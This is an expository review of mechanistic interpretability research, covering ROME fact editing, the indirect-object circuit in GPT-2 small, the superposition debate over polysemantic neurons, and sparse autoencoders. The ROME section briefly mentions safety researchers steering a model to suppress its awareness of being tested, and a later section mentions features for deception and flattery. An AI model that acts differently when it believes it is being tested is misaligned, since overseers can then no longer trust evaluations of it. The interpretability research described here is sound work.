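Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible.

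In tests on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine", the model edited with ROME always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary retraining of one layer also inserted every statement, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. However, ROME edits work in only one direction. For example, changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about which landmark a city is known for.

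In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues credited Vig and colleagues with the idea behind causal tracing, and Yonatan Belinkov was an author of both papers. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide by Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had used it two years earlier.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing barely predicted how well an edit would work at a given layer, even though the successful edits had seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they compared the share that causal tracing restored at a layer with how well ROME worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation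 in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model recalls a fact, since an edit can add a new answer at a place the old one never came from. For the same reason, their result doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about the location. Likewise, when safety researchers steer a model to suppress its awareness of a test, a change in behaviour doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

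### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to explain a whole behaviour from input to output. They chose the task from the patching example, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

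They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a refinement of Vig's method. Ordinary patching changes an activation for every later part of the model, while path patching changes it only along chosen connections, such as from one head's output to another head's queries. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. They found 26 heads of seven kinds this way.

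| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal from what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
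| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The signal from the S-inhibition heads carries more information about the position of the first "John" than about the name itself. The negative name movers are odd because they push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

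Three tests, each based on switching off heads by averaging, gave mixed results.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone does the task as well as the model | Logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of it |
| Completeness | Circuit and model still match after losing the same heads | Small gaps for random sets and whole classes, but up to 3.09 for the worst sets found |
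| Minimality | Every head matters once certain others are gone | Each head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56 |

The completeness test is necessary because a model may contain two circuits that can each do the task. An account that described only one would be perfectly faithful but miss half the mechanism. Removing that circuit from both the account and the model exposes the omission, because the account has nothing left while the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed the hardest version of this test, so it leaves out something important. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete account. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLP layers in place, although the model can't do the task without them.

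Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to prefer "John". Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which it did so from 0.7% to 23%. The share was only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

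### Checking hypotheses and automating the search

Redwood Research also published causal scrubbing in 2022, a procedure for testing a complete hypothesis about a mechanism. The researcher writes down what each part of the network should depend on, then replaces that part's activation with one from any other input that is the same in that respect. For instance, if a head signals only the position of the first "John", an activation from a sentence about Tom and Anna with the repeated name in the same place should work equally well. The more performance drops under all these replacements, the more the hypothesis leaves out. Each replacement is an interchange intervention, but here the researcher usually predicts that nothing will change. A wrong hypothesis can still pass if its mistakes cancel out.

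Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, and his colleagues automated much of it with an algorithm called ACDC. It goes through the connections from the output back to the input, replaces the value each one carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the model's predictions hardly change. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to choose a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC doesn't explain what the connections do.

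### Backup heads and rival explanations

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. This effect, called self-repair, means that ablation can badly underestimate a part's normal role. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. But Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that later layers also compensate for damage in a model trained without dropout.

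Other problems arise when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a later method from Geiger's group, trains a set of directions so that swapping the activations along them has the predicted effect. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that such a search can find directions the model doesn't normally use. For example, a layer might have two neurons. The first is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but would change the output if it weren't.

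Patching along the direction that weights both neurons equally, from an input with activations (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch activates the second neuron, and with it a path that is normally inactive. This makes the direction seem to encode the answer, even though patching both neurons completely gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that even explanations most people would accept can count as illusions by this definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that the problem is common, but researchers still need the check in the example, patching the whole component to see whether the effect survives.

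Even a flawless set of interventions may not single out one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks so small that they could list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction. The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any function, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Causal abstraction is therefore informative only if researchers limit how complicated the mapping may be, and they can't determine that limit from interventions alone.

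### What the MIB benchmark ranks highest

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits and features, but had mostly tested each on different tasks with different measures. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared them on the same tasks, including identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice science questions. They used four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

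For circuits, they compute the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, much as in the 75% example, and repeat this for circuits of many sizes. One score is the average of these shares, and a higher value means the circuits do the task better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without parts like the negative name movers can do better than the full model. The other score is the average distance of the shares from 1. A lower value means the circuits behave more like the model, and 0 is best.

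The best method overall was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which applies the gradient estimate described earlier to single connections and averages over five steps. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its distance score was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Patching every connection instead of estimating the effects scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. This method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing together.

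DAS did best on individual variables, such as the position of the right answer in a list. This is expected, since it is the only method in the comparison that learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. When the variable was a city's continent, DAS swaps in Gemma 2 had the predicted effect 75% of the time on average across layers, compared with 66% for selected neurons and 64% for selected features from a sparse autoencoder. No method produced convincing evidence that the models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers, so they may add in some other way.

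An open competition later that year improved on both results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods gave the best-performing circuits, and that discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave the circuits closest to the model. To find variables, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised its average score on the continent task in Llama 3.1 from 75% to as much as 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that Sutter's result applies here, because a flexible enough method can find a variable the model doesn't contain. They want further checks before anyone treats the higher scores as better explanations.

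## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers who intervene on a network have to decide which parts to change. They have swapped whole attention heads, single neurons and learned directions, but they disagree about which of these are the network's real units. In an informal note from 2022, Olah compared both neurons and feature directions to the variables in a program. By this analogy, a researcher who mistakes two units for one will misread every computation that uses either.

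Researchers doubted long before deep learning that neurons, the simplest candidate, were the right units for interpreting a network. Barez and colleagues cite work from 1986 on how a network can distribute one concept over many neurons. Polysemantic neurons present the reverse problem, since each one represents several concepts.

### From a nuisance to the main obstacle

In 2020, *Zoom In* gave two examples of polysemantic behavior in InceptionV1. In the first, a single neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. In the second, one neuron detected cars by looking for windows above wheels, but the next layer spread that signal across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought the network was saving space. As long as cars and dogs rarely appeared in the same spot, a later layer could distinguish the two signals. They called this superposition.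 At the time, it was a complication in a network whose early layers were mostly understandable.

Language models turned out to be harder to interpret. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the sentences that activated it most. A neuron often seemed to respond to a single clear theme when these sentences came from one collection of text, but to a different theme when they came from another. Directions that combined many neurons had the same problem. Part of the reason is that each collection covers only a small region of what BERT can represent, so the top sentences from it tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron does.

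In June 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing their activation function. This raised the share of MLP neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, but the researchers suspected that it had made some features harder to find. By then, polysemantic neurons threatened the plan to reverse-engineer networks, because the weights between such neurons have no clear meaning. Without a way to list a model's features, no one can rule out that one of them is dangerous.

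The following year, OpenAI measured the problem on a large scale. Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Given only this description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other passages.
3. The description's score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

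Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49). A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is uninterpretable, because GPT-4 may have described it badly or predicted badly from a good description. But when Anthropic had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer model, also in 2023, the scores were low too. According to Cammarata, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

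### Three features in two dimensions

In September 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used very small networks to find out when superposition pays. Each network had to compress n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the values of the features, and each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one of them. The network trains to minimise the average of

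loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The importance Iᵢ is the weight given to errors in feature i. The other setting is sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input.

Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. W can place the features 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so that each interferes with the other two by −0.5. If b is zero and each feature is either 0 or 1, the network recovers these values:

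| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads a single active feature exactly, because the ReLU removes the interference. It reads two active features as 0.5 each, and three cancel out completely. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.7% of cases:

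3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If all three features have an importance of 1, the triangle's average loss is about 0.004. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output 0.05 for the third, but the loss would then be 0.0475, about twelve times as high. If the features were active half of the time, the triangle would be worse, with a loss of 0.56 compared with 0.25 for dropping the third feature. When the features are active 5% of the time, dropping the third becomes better once that feature is less than about 6% as important as each of the others.

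Elhage and colleagues' networks learned such arrangements in training. With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, they represented only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% they represented all five as a pentagon. If the two dimensions in the triangle are neurons, the result looks like polysemanticity. The second neuron has an activation of 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, even if the two features are unrelated.

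This showed that superposition can help a network, but not that large networks use it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) points out that most studies of superposition assume features that are sparse and uncorrelated. If features 1 and 2 usually occurred together, the triangular arrangement would usually give 0.5 for both, and another arrangement would work better. The compressed layer in the basic toy network also has no ReLU of its own, which makes it a better model of a transformer's residual stream than of its MLP neurons.

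Some evidence did come from real language models. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represent phrases such as "social security" through combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, they found some neurons that respond almost exclusively to one broader feature, such as the language of a text.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though many people used the two terms interchangeably. The research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways neurons can become polysemantic. The simplest is a rotation. If two neurons store two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere and there are no more features than neurons.

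### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

Most researchers who accepted superposition stopped studying neurons and trained sparse autoencoders to find features instead. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was a mistake. He was disputing evidence he had helped produce, since he had found the car and dog circuit with Olah in 2019 and started OpenAI's project to describe neurons.

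His first argument is that if the network in that circuit had encoded the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron should read the combination and recover it. He reports that none does, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He also thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

His second argument is an experiment. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, so he retrained the network with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, yet 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated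 things the most. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one separate neurons for specific kinds.

This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size doesn't need to mix unrelated concepts to do its task. It is weaker evidence about what the original network did, because the improved one is different. So Cammarata also retrained the original design and tracked its hardest-to-interpret neurons through training. He reports that they expanded to cover neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

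He calls this process recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

Neurons in most current language models can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, so he counts each neuron's two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, one neuron activated strongly on text about the *Titanic* and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines.

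The 1.7% and 90% figures therefore measure different things, so the rise between them doesn't show progress on one scale. Bills and colleagues asked how well a description predicts a neuron's activations in GPT-2 XL, while Cammarata asked how many main jobs a pole has in a much newer model. A description could be right about the main job and still predict the activations badly.

### Testing neurons in language models

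Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits using only neurons. An advantage of these circuits is that they consist of the model's own components rather than those of a second network trained to approximate it.

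In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three ways. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be a rise of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. So the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations, at least on ordinary text.

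Next, they traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responded to tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

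Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a vague description such as "place names" would also separate passages about Colorado from most other text. Predicting the activation on each token is harder. When the neuron was strongly active, inserting the predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult without a good idea of what a neuron responds to.

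Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of its inputs didn't mention John.

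Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Under superposition, a neuron that stored both cats and cars would have to add something of both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. However, the lens expresses outputs as words, so it may miss a second role that no word describes.

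They also asked how neurons store facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact. This suggests that individual neurons can be interpreted but usually don't store a fact alone. In a companion study of practical uses, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

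### Why critics are not convinced

Cammarata's essay drew unusually wide attention for a technical work of nearly 26,000 words. Futurism's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI also had a business interest, as The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

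Several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections, which MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, since by his estimate researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

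Potts's description fits the essay, a self-described working hypothesis, better than it fits the November studies. Hilton's objection still applies to those studies, because a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest model, someone would still have to explain how about 286,000 of them together produce one token.

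The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although 12% were enough when the group ranked all the neurons together. Sparse activity can't settle the dispute about superposition. In the toy networks, superposition helped only when few features were active at a time, so both accounts predict that most neurons will be inactive on most tokens.

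Another concern is the text on which researchers test their descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text may do another in the rare situation that matters, which is also the lesson of the BERT illusion.

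There is also direct evidence that neurons aren't always the best units of analysis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image network AlexNet with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. The principal components captured the network's function more completely and were easier for people to understand. This result still fits Cammarata's view that early networks were messy for ordinary reasons.

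Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs more compression because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into parts, which showed fewer active parts in the MLP layers than neurons. If she is right, the toy networks describe a real phenomenon, and researchers' only mistake was applying it to neurons.

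### Results that would decide the question

The two accounts predict different things about neurons that respond to more than one kind of input.

| Test | If neurons store features in superposition | If Cammarata is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the jobs of one neuron with jobs taken from different neurons | No more closely related, and rarely needed together | Clearly more closely related |
| Look for later neurons that recover a feature from a combination of earlier ones | Common | Rare |
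| Train the same language model at several sizes | Smaller models mix more unrelated things | Smaller models have broader categories |

In the first test, the judge should see both real and shuffled pairs without knowing which are which. Almost any two things have something in common, so a person or AI agent looking for a link between cats and cars will probably find one. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% estimate, which could include this control. Cammarata's result, which is relevant to the third test, covers only an image network.

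A harder test would replace many neurons at once with what their descriptions predict. Nanda and colleagues did this successfully with formulas for most of the neurons in their modular-addition network. Goodfire's repair figure of 73% is for one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show whether small errors would add up across a layer. If a language model still worked with most of its neurons replaced, that would be very strong evidence that neurons are suitable units. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the descriptions might just be too short.

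None of these tests would identify the units of the residual stream. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers have to look for its features as directions.

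## Sparse autoencoders and the circuits built from them

Researchers who study features as directions must first find those directions, and a large model may contain millions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse-engineering into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor choices of parts, so researchers have to find better ones before they can understand the network. The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of second network that revealed the missing curve features in InceptionV1.

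### From photographs to language models

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns they could combine, only a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of natural photographs. Most of the patterns they found were edges at a particular place and angle, much like those that neurons in the brain's first visual area respond to. This technique is called sparse coding or dictionary learning, and the set of patterns is the dictionary.

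Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings in 2016. A word such as "tie" has a single embedding, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They found that the embedding was roughly a weighted sum of one direction per meaning, and that the method could recover these directions. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all the layers of a transformer's residual stream.

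Anthropic's experiments with toy networks had made superposition a leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues built on their report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Anthropic published its own study a few weeks later.

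That study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), explains why the team didn't just train a model with cleaner neurons. They had tried, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs that each require a different next token. If the neuron responds only to input A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two inputs, even without superposition.

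### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, and the decoder uses these to rebuild x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature has encoder weights eᵢ, a constant cᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. There are usually many more features than entries in x. Training minimises the average of

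loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, makes every active feature cost something, and λ sets the price.

The toy network with three features in two dimensions shows how this separates features that overlap. It stored them at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE can use these directions as both its encoder weights and its decoder directions, with all constants at zero. When feature 2 is active, x is (−0.5, 0.87), and the encoder's totals are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Replacing the negative totals with zero leaves only feature 2, with an activation of 1, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. The feature activations 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 would also rebuild x exactly, but the penalty rules them out because it would be 2.5λ instead of λ.

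The penalty also has an unwanted effect, called shrinkage. Suppose a feature's true strength is 1, λ is 0.2, and the SAE gives it the activation a. The loss is

(1 − a)² + 0.2a

At a = 1 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.2. At a = 0.9 the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, which is the minimum, so the SAE learns to output 0.9. With this λ it subtracts 0.1 from every feature, so a feature with a true strength of 0.3 shrinks by a third, and one below 0.1 becomes zero.

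A top-k SAE avoids shrinkage by keeping only the k largest feature activations and setting the rest to zero. Because k already limits the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. This leaves only the reconstruction error, (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1. Gated SAEs, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to estimate its strength. The penalty applies only to the decision, so it doesn't reduce the estimated strength.

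### Legible features, from one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors. They mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 features. One feature responded to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew text, although they found no neuron with Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly.

To see whether such features were typical, one of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest ones alone can be misleading. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, the figure Cammarata cited. The sample was only 162 features and neurons, and the rater was an author, but an automated test gave a similar result. Given a description of a feature, Claude was right 74% of the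 time about which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

It was unclear whether this would work on a model that people actually used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

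One feature in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones include mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The team also found features for deception, flattery and security flaws in code, but warned that having a feature for lying doesn't mean a model will lie.

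In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for a day to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature fixed at a high value. The model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, and when people asked about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. The demonstration made SAEs famous outside the field. It showed that the feature can make the model write about the bridge, but the researchers had raised the feature far above its normal range, so the demonstration is little evidence of the feature's role in ordinary text.

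A month later, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), in which Leo Gao and others trained a top-k SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. At Anthropic, the share of features that were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, had risen from 2% in the smallest Claude SAE to 65% in the largest. OpenAI eliminated almost all dead features in its own SAEs by also training them to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed.

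### What the features leave out

No SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly. To measure the damage, researchers replace the model's original activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions. OpenAI instead expressed the damage as lost training compute. With the reconstruction from the 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The damage looks more serious in these terms than as a percentage of the loss, because small differences in loss can separate a strong model from a much weaker one.

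Larger SAEs leave out less, but they tend to split one feature into several. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits, and the team eventually found that the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. All three distinctions are real, so it isn't obvious which SAE has the right features. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a smaller SAE gives a coarser summary of the same underlying set of features.

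Absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover, is harder to defend. A feature for American cities may then activate for all of them except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the direction for "American city" is (1, 0) and the one for "New York" is (0, 1), so a mention of New York gives (1, 1). Using two separate features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single New York feature that points along the diagonal reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by switching off the city feature for New York. Someone who used the city feature to monitor mentions of American cities would miss one of the most common. "Matryoshka" SAEs reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without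 the rest, so that specific features can't fill gaps left by general ones.

Perhaps the most troubling fault of SAEs is that their features depend on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both. Bricken and colleagues had found close matches for their DNA and Hebrew features in a second model, but they had chosen those features to study. One SAE's features are therefore not a complete list of what the model represents. The other 70% may still be meaningful, since each SAE might find a different part of a much larger set.

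### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Even a perfect SAE would describe only the activations at one point in a model, not how the model computes them. An MLP layer sits between the features of one layer and those of the next, and a typical feature is spread over very many of its neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

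In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with the transcoder. On prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, the replacement model gave the same next token as the original half of the time.

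That is too inaccurate for studying particular answers, so for each prompt the team makes two corrections. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one as "error nodes", and they fix the attention weights at the values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

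effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

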